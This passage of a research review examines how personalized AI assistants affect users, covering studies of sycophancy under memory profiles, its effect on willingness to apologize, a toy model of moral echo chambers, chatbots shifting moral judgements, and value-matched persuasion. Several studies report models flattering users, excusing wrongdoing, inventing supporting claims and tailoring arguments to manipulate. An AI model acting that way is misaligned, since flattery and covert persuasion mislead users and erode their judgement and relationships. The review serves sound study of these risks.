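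In debates the result was the opposite. The model first argued for a position, such as that biofuels are a sustainable way to cut emissions, and the user then said only whether they agreed. Personalized replies were more open to the user's position in 70.4 percent of comparisons on average, and in 72.6 percent when the user disagreed. A follow-up on one model, Qwen 3 235B, found no such effect when neutral text replaced the description, so the extra text alone did not explain the effect.

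Kelley and Riedl attribute the difference to the role a conversation suggests for the assistant. An adviser can base a diagnosis on personal details, while a peer in a debate uses them to find common ground. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it by keeping the topic fixed and changing only the role.

The debate result is also weaker than it first appears, because being open to someone's view is not the same as giving in to it. In a longer test with ten rounds of argument, also on Qwen, giving the model a description of its opponent did not make it abandon its position significantly more often unless the opponent also argued from invented personal experience. The result was the same when the user pressed for something that would undermine their own long-term goal, such as extreme workouts instead of gradual training.

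There is also reason to doubt that the advice result shows independence. The researchers attached the user descriptions at random, so a model that reinterpreted someone's problem in light of their personality was relying on details with no known connection to the problem. Suppose the description of the person with the cheating friend mentions anxiety. The assistant may answer that the real issue is her fear of conflict. That challenges her framing, but it also replaces a moral question with a guess about her character, which is closer to stereotyping than to independent judgement.

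### Why the results differ

The findings conflict most clearly on the Reddit dilemmas, because both studies used posts whose posters the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made three of five models much more likely to excuse the user, while Kelley and Riedl found no change in blame in any of their nine models.

The studies' results probably differ partly because they used different kinds of profile. A memory profile drawn from someone's own conversations is likely to be relevant to a student's everyday conflict, but a random description usually won't be. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same contrast within a single experiment, where a matching profile increased agreement and a mismatched one did not. The memory profiles also came with a request to personalize, whereas Kelley and Riedl gave no instruction about how to use the description.

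The wording of the question may matter too. Jain and colleagues kept the first-person appeal "Was I wrong?" and limited answers to 75 words. In such a short reply, a sentence of sympathy can easily replace criticism. Kelley and Riedl reduced each post to a neutral summary and asked whether the user was justified, which gives the assistant less reason to comfort the user.

The studies also used different measures. Jain and colleagues counted how often the answer contained no criticism. Kelley and Riedl compared two answers to see which had more of a given quality, but this can't show whether either answer was acceptable. If both answers excuse the user completely, they tie.

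The advice results are also compatible, because an assistant can question how a user frames a problem and still endorse a false claim within it. It might tell the user with the cheating friend that she takes on too much responsibility for other people, and then add that the company will never notice such small sums. One experiment would correctly record this response as more independent, and the other as inappropriate agreement.

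Together, the experiments support the modest claim that personalization tends to make models agree more when the profile fits the user and comes shortly before the question. The increase ranges from almost nothing to a great deal depending on the model and the prompt, which suggests that developers can reduce it, for instance by withholding the profile from questions that call for correction. It is unknown whether moral profiles increase agreement more or less than other profiles do. They might increase it more, because they give the model reasons to use as well as a position to favour. The residency answer in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment, in which the model invented "arrangements in place" for the neighbours, is a single example of this concern.

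### What agreement does to a quarrel

An assistant's excessive agreement would matter less if people discounted its praise. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. The experiments measured how sycophancy affects people, whatever its cause, and did not involve moral profiles.

To measure how common such agreement is, the researchers first gave 11 models 2,000 posts whose writers the Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases. The Decoder quotes an answer to someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was all right. The most popular human reply was that the lack of bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said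 it was unfortunate that the park had provided no bins.

In two experiments with 1,605 Americans, participants imagined being in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that either endorsed or criticized their actions. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

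| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures are the average differences between people who got the sycophantic answers and people who got the critical ones. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, where people already knew the history and had their own views, but one conversation still reduced willingness to make amends by about 10 percent. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received endorsement.

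The experiments had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap comes from flattery making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The gap matters either way to someone deciding how an assistant should behave, but it doesn't measure how much less willing people are to apologize after a sycophantic answer than if they had asked nobody. The researchers also measured intentions right after the conversation and didn't follow up on whether anyone reconciled.

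Suppose a memory profile turns 45 more answers in every hundred from critical to approving, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each of those answers lowered willingness to make amends by 0.49 points on the seven-point scale, as in the live chats, the average would fall by roughly 0.22 points (0.45 × 0.49). With the average rise of 7 percentage points that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured, it would fall by only about 0.03. The conflicts and models differ between the experiments, so these estimates show only the rough size of the effect. They suggest that an ordinary profile does little harm in one conversation, and that the harm would come from particularly susceptible models or from repetition.

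Users are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. Participants rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the model more and were about 13 percent more willing to use it again. Many called the model objective or fair. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, participants who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly affected. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that the reply came from a machine changed how strongly participants felt they were in the right.

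In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may help explain the effect. A moral profile could make that omission easier to miss. Suppose the user has already reported her friend without warning, the friend has stopped speaking to her, and she asks whether she did anything wrong. An assistant whose profile of her emphasizes fairness can praise her for standing up for honest colleagues and never mention how the friend found out. That answer would sound principled but be as one-sided as plain flattery.

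An assistant can also use its knowledge of a user's values to criticize her choices. If she is high in loyalty, it can tell her that by her own standards she owed her friend a conversation first. People may be more willing to listen to such criticism than developers fear. Park and colleagues' participants most often consulted the adviser that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of their expected choice.

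## Can a personalized assistant become a moral echo chamber?

One agreeable answer does little harm, but people who rely on an assistant may consult it hundreds of times. If it keeps repeating users' own values back to them, small effects could add up over months. Users could become surer of their moral views, or more extreme in them, and less willing to listen to anyone else.

### Views left out and views distrusted

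In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, a person doesn't hear other views, often because their friends or news sources happen to agree with them. In an echo chamber, the person may hear other views but has learned to distrust the people who hold them. A good opposing argument can help someone out of a bubble, but someone in an echo chamber already has a reason to dismiss it, and hearing it may even confirm what their own side predicted about the opposition.

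In this report, a moral echo chamber combines the two conditions. An assistant could easily leave views out. For example, a user whose profile puts tradition first might ask whether to leave the family farm. If the assistant plays down self-direction every time the subject comes up, the user will rarely hear it make the case for a life of their own. Nobody has to intend this, because it follows from fitting each answer to the profile.

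The assistant would have to do more to teach the user to distrust other people. It might suggest that the friends who urge the user to leave have only ever cared about money. A model that tends to agree could do this when the user is already complaining about those friends. Even without criticizing anyone, the assistant might be so patient and agreeable that a brother who argues back seems unreasonable by comparison.

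An assistant is less dangerous than a sect in one respect, because a sect can cut its members off from outsiders, while an assistant's users still hear from family, colleagues and newspapers. But members of a sect usually know which views it favors. Users of a personalized assistant can't see what it tells other people, so they may mistake an answer tailored to them for the general view.

### A small model of drift

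A simple calculation helps to separate the ways in which an assistant could affect a user's views. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that views on some moral question lie along a line, with the average view at 0 and the user at a distance x from it. The assistant answers from the position b·x. If b is 0, it answers everyone from the average view, if b is 1, it mirrors the user, and if b is above 1, it exaggerates the user's position. Each exchange moves the user a fraction a of the way towards the assistant, so the new distance is

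x + a(bx − x) = x(1 + a(b − 1))

and a user who started at x₀ stands, after t exchanges, at

x₀(1 + a(b − 1))^t

The table uses a = 0.05 and t = 50.

| b | What the assistant does | Distance after 50 exchanges, as a multiple of the starting distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answers everyone from the average view | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | Meets the user halfway | 0.28 |
| 1 | Mirrors the user | 1.00 |
| 1.3 | Exaggerates the user's position by 30 percent | 2.11 |

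An assistant that only mirrors users' moral views entrenches those views, whereas an unadapted assistant would have drawn users towards the average. To polarize users, the assistant has to answer from a more extreme position than theirs, as it might if its profile of them is exaggerated. Language models often exaggerate the positions of political parties. If they do the same with moral profiles, users' views could shift over time to match those profiles.

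How far the user drifts also depends on whether the profile changes. The distance doubles only if the assistant re-estimates the user's position after every exchange and exaggerates each new estimate by 30 percent. If it keeps its first estimate, the user approaches but never exceeds 1.3 times the starting distance. A memory profile that software keeps rewriting is therefore riskier in this respect than a questionnaire the user fills in once. If friends and family pull the user back towards the starting point as strongly as the assistant pulls, the user settles at 1/(2 − b) times the starting distance, which is 1.43 when b = 1.3.

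The model leaves out certainty, so it cannot show that someone could stay at the same point on the line and become much surer of being right. It also omits distrust, so at most it describes a bubble and its effects. Whether real assistants resemble it depends on how far their answers lean towards the user (b) and how far conversations move people (a).

### Do profiles narrow the answers?

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how information about a user changes the answers of 13 models. The models received a user profile, excerpts from earlier conversations, both, or neither. The profiles had ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and preferences, but not moral values.

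To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 fictional users with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request, they pooled the options the models had suggested to any of the users, about 20 in total, and marked which would be useful to each user. An answer's score is the share of that user's useful options that it included.

A second score measures sycophancy. A judge model compared each answer with a general answer to the same question and rated how far it drifted towards the user's preferences. Some questions came from people on Reddit who had behaved badly, and others called for a neutral view of a topic on which the user had a preference. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale on which 100 means no drift. The table shows averages over the 13 models, calculated from the published results.

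| What the model received | Useful options included | Resistance to drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 81.3% | 86.9 |
| Earlier conversations | 55.0% | 67.3 |
| Profile | 43.5% | 30.9 |
| Both | 39.6% | 25.3 |

The paper's two main figures are an average degradation of 41.7 percent for narrowing and 61.7 percent for sycophancy. Both are differences between the top and bottom rows, so they are falls in percentage points or scale points, and the second does not mean that 61.7 percent of answers were sycophantic. With both kinds of information, users lost about half of the useful options they would otherwise have seen.

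The narrowing figure should be interpreted with care because it counts every omitted useful idea as a loss, and a personalized answer should omit some. Someone who asks a friend for ideas wants the few that suit them. But this doesn't justify all the omissions. Wang and colleagues found that how often the models left out useful options varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, which suggests that the models were partly choosing by stereotype.

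The size of the effect is also uncertain. In a separate analysis of 200 combinations of user and question, Wang and colleagues estimated that a profile lowered the share of useful options by only 5.5 points, and that earlier conversations lowered it by 2.5. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the fall of nearly 40 points in the averages. In both analyses, personalization narrows the answers, and the profile has a larger effect than earlier conversations.

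Another test comes closer to measuring b. The researchers took questions on which the models had favoured the user's side and reversed the preference in the profile. The answer switched sides in 94.8 percent of cases, so b is clearly above zero on such questions. But the test can't distinguish a model that matches the user's position from one that overshoots it, and no experiment described so far makes that distinction for moral values.

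Wang and colleagues say preference narrowing reinforces echo chambers, but they measured the answers, not the effects on readers. A moral profile might narrow answers more than the profiles in their study did. The prompt that Poole and Jahanbakhsh found most effective names the values to rank lower, so it deliberately plays down some relevant considerations. When asked about the cheating friend, an assistant with a loyalty profile could give sound advice without mentioning the colleagues who file honest claims.

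### Do conversations move people's moral views?

The evidence that chatbots can change moral judgements comes mostly from experiments in which the chatbot was instructed to change them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral the acts in several scenarios were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided discussing morality.

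The persuasive chatbot always argued against a participant's first rating of an act, for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table gives average ratings for the 26 people who had scenarios of both kinds and returned for the follow-up.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
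| Argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Talked about other things | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Participants' opinions shifted in the direction the chatbot promoted, and the shift was still there two weeks later. Opinions moved slightly further during those two weeks, but not by a statistically significant amount. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they probably didn't notice that one of them was influencing their opinions.

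If we take the midpoint of the scale as the chatbot's position, a conversation closed about two thirds of the gap when the chatbot argued for strictness and about a sixth when it argued for leniency. Four exchanges at a = 0.05 would close a little more than a sixth, so the invented value of a is not absurd for a chatbot that tries to persuade.

These numbers may overstate the chatbot's influence. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so some of the movement might have happened without it. Average ratings for the control scenarios stayed flat, but this is only partly reassuring, since high and low ratings could have moved inwards and cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. Judgements of how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved barely changed, however.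 Participants were also tested only on the scenarios they had discussed, and someone who has become more lenient about one manager has not necessarily changed their values.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* describes a longer treatment, in which 124 participants discussed 20 dilemmas with a model that consistently favoured either rules or consequences. They exchanged an average of 49 messages with it, close to the 50 exchanges in the illustration above. Each model raised participants' scores only on the kind of judgement it was built to favour, so having seen the dilemmas before is unlikely to explain the increase. Most of each shift remained two weeks later. In a second experiment, such shifts also affected how people evaluated social and political policies, which suggests that the influence extends beyond the dilemmas.

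Both experiments tested directed influence, in which the chatbot argued for a position the researchers had chosen, whatever the participant valued. An assistant that mirrors its user applies no such pressure. The experiments therefore show that *a* can be well above zero, which is necessary for a moral echo chamber to make people more extreme, but they don't show that a personalized assistant has that effect. The Hong Kong chatbot drew people towards the middle of the scale, which suggests that an assistant that argues with its users could make some of them more moderate.

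### Who moves whom?

In an ordinary conversation, the user may influence the assistant more than the assistant influences the user. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured influence in both directions in *Beyond One-Way Influence*. They gave each of 266 Americans a controversial topic, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some participants read a fixed statement that opposed their view. The others debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to start from the opposite side. In half of those debates, the model also had the participant's demographics, a short self-description, and the opinion and reasons they had given beforehand.

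| What the participant did | Average change in the participant's opinion | Average change in the model's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debated the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated the personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The changes are measured on a five-point scale, regardless of direction. Debating did not change people's opinions significantly more than reading a statement did. The model's position moved much further, mostly towards the participant's. With the standard chatbot, the average gap between participant and model fell from 3.46 points to 1.71, and the model usually ended up close to neutral.

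An instruction to disagree may therefore wear off within a single conversation. The assistant starts out disagreeing with the user, and after ten minutes it has moved halfway toward the user's view. Participants noticed that the gap had narrowed but underestimated by how much. Jiang and colleagues worry that, over longer periods, users might mistake this gradual shift for independent confirmation that they were right.

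The effect of personalization is less certain than Jiang and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it amplified the shifts on both sides, but the personalized chatbot moved only 0.29 points further than the standard one, and a rough calculation from the published averages gives that difference a margin of error of about 0.34. Participants also rated the two chatbots as about equally sycophantic. A chatbot without a profile gives way nearly as readily because it can already infer the user's views from their arguments.

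People barely changed their views here, although they changed them a lot in the experiments on moral judgement. One likely reason is that GPT-4o conceded to users and so put little pressure on them, whereas the models that favoured rules or consequences argued consistently from those principles. The topics also differed, and people may hold firmer views on tracking children than on whether a stranger should have promoted a cousin.

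### Do people choose agreement, and does it harden them?

If users can pick their assistant, some will create an echo chamber for themselves. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested this with political news. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT 5.1, one that used left-leaning news sites and reflected left-leaning principles, and another that used right-leaning sites and reflected right-leaning principles. Both also consulted independent fact-checkers where possible. In the first experiment, 412 Americans used both chatbots to check headlines. In the second, 293 others chose one after seeing examples of the outlets each relied on.

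Most liberals (88.8 percent) chose the left-leaning chatbot, and most conservatives (64.2 percent) chose the right-leaning one. Three quarters of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, so agreement can't have been the only thing people were looking for.

What happened next is more encouraging. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after talking to the chatbot.

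| The chatbot's verdict | Change in trust in true headlines | Change in trust in false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 and +1.09 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 and −1.02 | +0.45 and +0.27 |

Each cell gives the figure from the first experiment, followed by the figure from the second. Corrections worked even when the chatbot belonged to the other side. He and colleagues found one sign of distrust. When a true headline was unwelcome to the participant's side, a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust in the headline less than one that seemed moderate. They found no such pattern for false headlines.

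In Nguyen's terms, these users would enter a bubble if given the choice, but most of them were not in an echo chamber, since they still listened to the other side when they encountered it. This openness has a drawback, because people also followed wrong verdicts, as the bottom row of the table shows. It is also unclear whether people are as open on moral questions. A headline is true or false, and a chatbot of any political leaning can cite evidence about it. Someone who accepts a conservative chatbot's account of what happened at a border may still reject its view of what a country owes to migrants, and may think worse of anyone who holds that view.

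In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that short conversations about politics with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People also tended to see the agreeable chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as biased.

This result counts against the simple model, in which a chatbot that mirrors people's views leaves those views unchanged. An agreeable chatbot may slightly exaggerate the user's position, or it may supply arguments for it that are new to the user. Someone who starts with one reason for a view and ends with five has grounds to hold it more strongly, even if the chatbot never exaggerated it.

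The ratings of bias also suggest how an assistant could teach users to distrust other people without criticizing anyone. If users come to see agreement as a sign that an adviser is fair, anyone who disagrees will look partisan, including a friend with a good point. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that, in personal conflicts, many participants called a model objective or fair for taking their side. Rathje and colleagues studied political attitudes and general agreeableness, so we don't yet know whether an assistant with a moral profile would have the same effect.

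### Five days with a profile that included values

In an experiment on personalization in general, Akbulut and colleagues gave some participants an assistant that had information about their moral values and let them use it for several days. The intake survey included questions from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a short Schwartz questionnaire and a left–right scale. For a third of the participants, a language model turned the answers, along with facts about their work, health, hobbies and personality, into a plain-English description that the chatbot received in every session. The daily topics included how to set boundaries and what it means to forgive someone, so moral values were often relevant.

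Even so, repeated use mattered more than personalization. In all groups, people's ratings of how close they felt to the chatbot rose by about 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, and neither kind of personalization sped this up. People with a personalized chatbot were at first less willing to act on its advice, by 0.34 to 0.39 points on a seven-point scale. The information used to personalize the chatbot can't fully explain this reluctance, because it also appeared on the first day in the group whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions, when there were none to remember. The instruction to personalize may have contributed.

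Some results bear on whether people keep hearing other views. After five days, participants felt more comfortable asking the chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend or an expert. Those with an unpersonalized chatbot or one with a memory had also become less comfortable asking other people, but those whose chatbot had the survey profile had not. The survey-profile group ended 0.30 points higher than the unpersonalized group in comfort with asking an expert. If people withdraw from human advisers, the cause may be regular chatbot use more than a profile of their values. But every participant used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how people would have changed without one.

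These findings cast some doubt on the idea of a personalized echo chamber, but they don't refute it. Akbulut and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a smaller daily effect could still matter after a year. They also told the chatbot to use only clearly relevant details and not to speculate about anything the participant hadn't stated. A product that infers a profile from old conversations and uses it freely might behave differently.

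Most importantly, they did not measure whether anyone's moral views had changed. They could easily have done so by repeating the moral foundations questions after the last session and comparing the groups. None of the experiments described here gave people an assistant that used their moral profile and then tested their moral views. The two experiments on moral judgement did follow up with participants, but only for about two weeks, and their chatbots were not adapted to participants' values.

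### The opposite worry: everyone drifting towards one default

An assistant without a moral profile of each user would still influence its users. If millions of people take advice from a few assistants that answer everyone from the same moral position, they may all drift towards it. In the illustration, when b is 0, every user's distance from the average shrinks to 8 percent of its original value after 50 exchanges.

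A real assistant's default position may also differ from the average user's. Suppose two users stand at +1 and −1, and the assistant always answers from +0.5. After 50 exchanges with a = 0.05, they stand at 0.54 and 0.38. The gap between them has shrunk from 2 to about 0.15, and their average has moved from 0 to 0.46, close to the assistant's position. Most default models lean towards care and fairness, so the views of a user who puts loyalty first would shift the most.

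*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* raises this concern about whole populations. Because so many people use these systems, even modest shifts in individuals could together change how moral views are distributed across society. Teng and colleagues likewise warn that people may come to reason like the models and that society may lose ideological diversity. Neither experiment shows this happening, since a group's average can rise whether or not its members become more alike.

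An assistant that mirrors its user's moral views preserves the differences between people but reduces the variety of views each person hears. If assistants instead share a default moral view, people with unusual views are exposed to a different one, but the differences between people shrink. A society in which every assistant mirrors its user could look diverse in a survey yet get little benefit from that diversity, because much of the value of moral disagreement comes from people having to answer each other.

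Moral convergence can be progress, and few people regret that most now agree slavery is wrong. But that agreement came out of long public argument, in which opponents of slavery had to persuade others and its defenders had to answer them. Agreement that comes from using the same product is much weaker evidence that the shared view is right, and the company that makes the product can change the view with its next update.

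An assistant that mirrors its users leaves each of them with their own errors, which people with other views can still point out. A shared default that is wrong about something pulls everyone towards the same error, so fewer people are left to notice it. This supports tolerating some mirroring, particularly on questions where thoughtful people disagree. The argument is weaker for users whose views are already extreme, because an exaggerated profile would move them furthest and they may have few friends left who argue back.

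## Can arguments framed in a user's own values manipulate them?

An assistant can use a moral profile to change a user's mind as well as to agree with them. If it knows that a user cares about loyalty, it can present almost any conclusion as the loyal one. This is called value-matched framing, and psychologists have mostly studied one form of it, moral reframing, in which a speaker argues for a position that the listener's political side usually opposes by appealing to moral concerns that side holds. How worrying this is depends on how well it works and on what makes an influence manipulative.

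### Environmental protection as a matter of purity

In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) studied why the environment divides Americans so sharply. They had coders rate the moral content of 51 campaign videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces about the environment, from 0 to 6 for each of the five moral foundations. Care scored highest in both (3.66 in the videos and 2.47 in the opinion pieces) and purity lowest (2.21 and 1.24). They suspected that environmentalists had been arguing in terms that appeal mainly to other liberals.

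In the main experiment, 308 people read one of three texts. The first described the harm people do to nature, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and cracked earth. The second described how contaminated the environment has become and how important it is to purify it, with pictures of a city under a cloud of pollution, a person drinking dirty water and a forest covered in rubbish. The third was a history of neckties. Conservatives who read the purity text scored 0.60 points higher on pro-environmental attitudes than those who read about harm, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals' attitudes were much the same whichever text they read. Among readers of the purity text, liberals and conservatives no longer differed significantly in their general attitudes, but they still differed in belief in global warming.

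For conservatives, this result is an estimate for someone one standard deviation to the right of the sample's average. Because the sample leaned left, that person scores only 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), just past the midpoint. The researchers also used ideology as a stand-in for moral values, which they did not measure.

It is also unclear why the text worked. Conservatives who read it reported more disgust than those who read about harm, and the disgust explained part of the effect. But Feinberg and Willer consider the simpler possibility that conservative readers took the writer for a fellow conservative and therefore trusted the text more.

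### The same technique on both sides

*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) extended the idea to other issues and to liberal readers. In each of four experiments, between 258 and 306 participants read a short opinion article and then rated their support for a policy from 1 to 5.

| Position argued for | Reason given in the reframed article | Readers whose support rose | Rise in support | Compared with |
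|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Purity: uninsured people mean more disease | Conservatives | 0.38 | A fairness argument |
| High military spending | Fairness: the military helps poor people to advance | Liberals | 0.52 | A loyalty and authority argument |
| Same-sex marriage | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic citizens | Conservatives | 0.58 | A fairness argument |
| English as the official language | Fairness: immigrants would face less discrimination | Liberals | 0.42 | An unrelated article |

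Only the last experiment measured participants' moral values. To measure how much each person prioritized fairness, the researchers subtracted the average of the person's other four foundation scores from their fairness score, much as Schwartz values are scored. The article raised support by 0.48 points among people who gave fairness relatively high priority and had no significant effect on people who gave it relatively low priority.

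This is the most direct evidence in the series that matching an argument to a person's values matters. However, people who valued fairness highly were also more opposed to official English at the start, so their views had more room to change. The only other article was about neckties, so the experiment can't show whether an argument based on a different value would have changed their views just as much.

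People seldom frame arguments in the other side's values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered them a chance of a bonus if they succeeded. Only 9 percent appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, while 34 percent wrote something that contradicted those values. Of 84 conservatives who wrote to liberals in favour of making English the official language, 8 percent appealed to care or fairness. But when other participants compared two ready-made articles, 64 percent of liberals and 85 percent of conservatives picked the one framed in the other side's values as more likely to persuade that side.

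Until recently, a campaign that wanted to reframe arguments in its audience's values needed a writer who understood other people's morals unusually well, and it could produce only a few versions. A language model removes the need for such a writer and can produce a version for every user.

### Does the match help, or does the mismatch hurt?

*From Gulf to Bridge* belongs to a much larger literature on fitting messages to people's goals, needs and values. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) is a meta-analysis of 702 experiments with a total of 206,482 participants. Matched messages were more persuasive than comparison messages, with an average correlation of r = 0.20. If the two groups are equal in size and their scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen reader of the matched message will be more persuaded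 than a randomly chosen reader of the comparison message about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Meta-analyses of other kinds of matching, such as by age, usually find correlations below 0.10, which corresponds to less than 56 percent.

That average covers many kinds of motivation, of which moral values are only one, and the effects varied a good deal. They were smaller when researchers matched messages to lasting differences between individuals than when they matched them to the situation, and smaller when they measured a motivation than when they induced it. An assistant with a moral profile is in the less favourable position on both counts. The effects were also larger when the comparison message conflicted with people's motivations, which raises a question about what the experiments measure. The advantage of a matched message over a mismatched one has two parts:

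matched − mismatched = (matched − neutral) + (neutral − mismatched)

The difference in effect between a matched and a mismatched message combines what a persuader gains by knowing the listener's values with what a persuader loses by getting them wrong. An experiment needs a neutral message to separate the two. In the purity experiment, 0.39 of the 0.60-point difference was gain. The other 0.21 was the amount by which the harm text fell short of the neutral text about neckties, which Feinberg and Willer considered too small to count as an effect. In the experiment on same-sex marriage, nearly all of the difference was gain.

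*Green and Good* (2024) describes a preregistered experiment in which 715 American participants filled in a short version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, then read either a general statement about climate change or the same statement followed by an argument from one of the five foundations. Matching the argument to a person's values or ideology did not increase support for climate policy. It didn't raise ratings of the message's effectiveness either. Mismatch lowered those ratings only for care and loyalty. People who gave little weight to one of these two foundations rated the corresponding message less effective than the general statement, but their policy views did not change.

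Several factors may explain the difference from the earlier work. The messages were under 100 words, about a third as long as the 2015 articles, and each used a single moral foundation. Climate change has also become more polarized, so more people may have settled views. And 63 percent of participants were liberals, many of whom already supported the policies about as strongly as they could.

Ideology may also be the wrong guide to which arguments match a person's values. The preprint *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people. Care was the top moral value for most liberals and most conservatives. Climate messages fitted to a person's actual top value modestly increased concern and policy support across the political spectrum. Messages that assumed the wrong top value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

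A conservative may care more about purity than a liberal does and still care more about suffering than about purity. American averages on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire are consistent with this, since political moderates score far higher on care than on purity. The usual advice to talk to conservatives about purity confuses these two comparisons. An assistant that guesses a conservative's moral priorities from their party would therefore often choose the wrong value, and may persuade less well than if it had not tailored its argument.

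Yet purity arguments can work on a broad audience. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026) compared 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy among 31,324 Americans, and an appeal to binding foundations such as purity was among the most effective, including among Republicans. Nobody tailored that text to individual readers. It may have worked because it was a good argument that people rarely hear, in which case a persuader could use it without profiling anyone. Similarly, a summary of *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* reports that, among 13,544 participants, most messages shifted attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, by similar amounts for both parties, and that none reliably increased donations.

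### What language models add

Experiments with language models have mostly matched messages to something other than moral values. The main exception is *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), a series of fairly small experiments in which ChatGPT wrote messages for people with particular personality traits, political ideologies or moral foundations. Overall, the personalized messages were more influential than the others, but much of the evidence is people's own ratings of how persuasive they found a message.

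In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 demographic and political details about each participant and had it write a message on a political issue. The messages changed opinions, but personalized messages were no more persuasive than generic ones.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had people debate either a human or GPT-4, and gave some of these opponents the person's demographics and party. GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than human opponents when it had this information, but not when it lacked it. The contrast between these two results is weaker evidence that personalization increases persuasion than a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the information would be. In the much larger experiments in *The levers of political persuasion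 with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), personalization increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Training models to persuade and prompting them to supply more information had much larger effects.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured behaviour, though with very small sums. In two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six social media posts from cancer charities and decided how much of a ten-cent bonus to give to each. People wrote half of the posts, and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, and some were tailored to the participant's own combination of age, gender, ideology and religiosity. Others were tailored to a different combination, so an older, religious, conservative man might read a post meant for a young, secular, liberal woman.

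In the first experiment, correctly personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly personalized posts raised the least. In the second experiment, shown in the table, correct personalization increased donations compared with a generic post, and wrong personalization made no difference.

| | Correctly personalized | Generic | Wrongly personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus given to each charity | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
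| Rated persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (1–7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |
| Rated persuasiveness of people's posts (1–7) | 4.53 | 4.40 | 4.44 |

The ratings and the donations showed different results. GPT-4.5's personalized posts seemed no more persuasive than its generic ones, but a wrong guess about the reader's profile lowered their score by 0.39 points. Posts written by people showed no such drop, perhaps because GPT-4.5 relied more on the description it received, which makes an error more obvious. Real errors would usually be smaller than those tested here, because the wrong profile was the opposite of the right one on nearly every trait.

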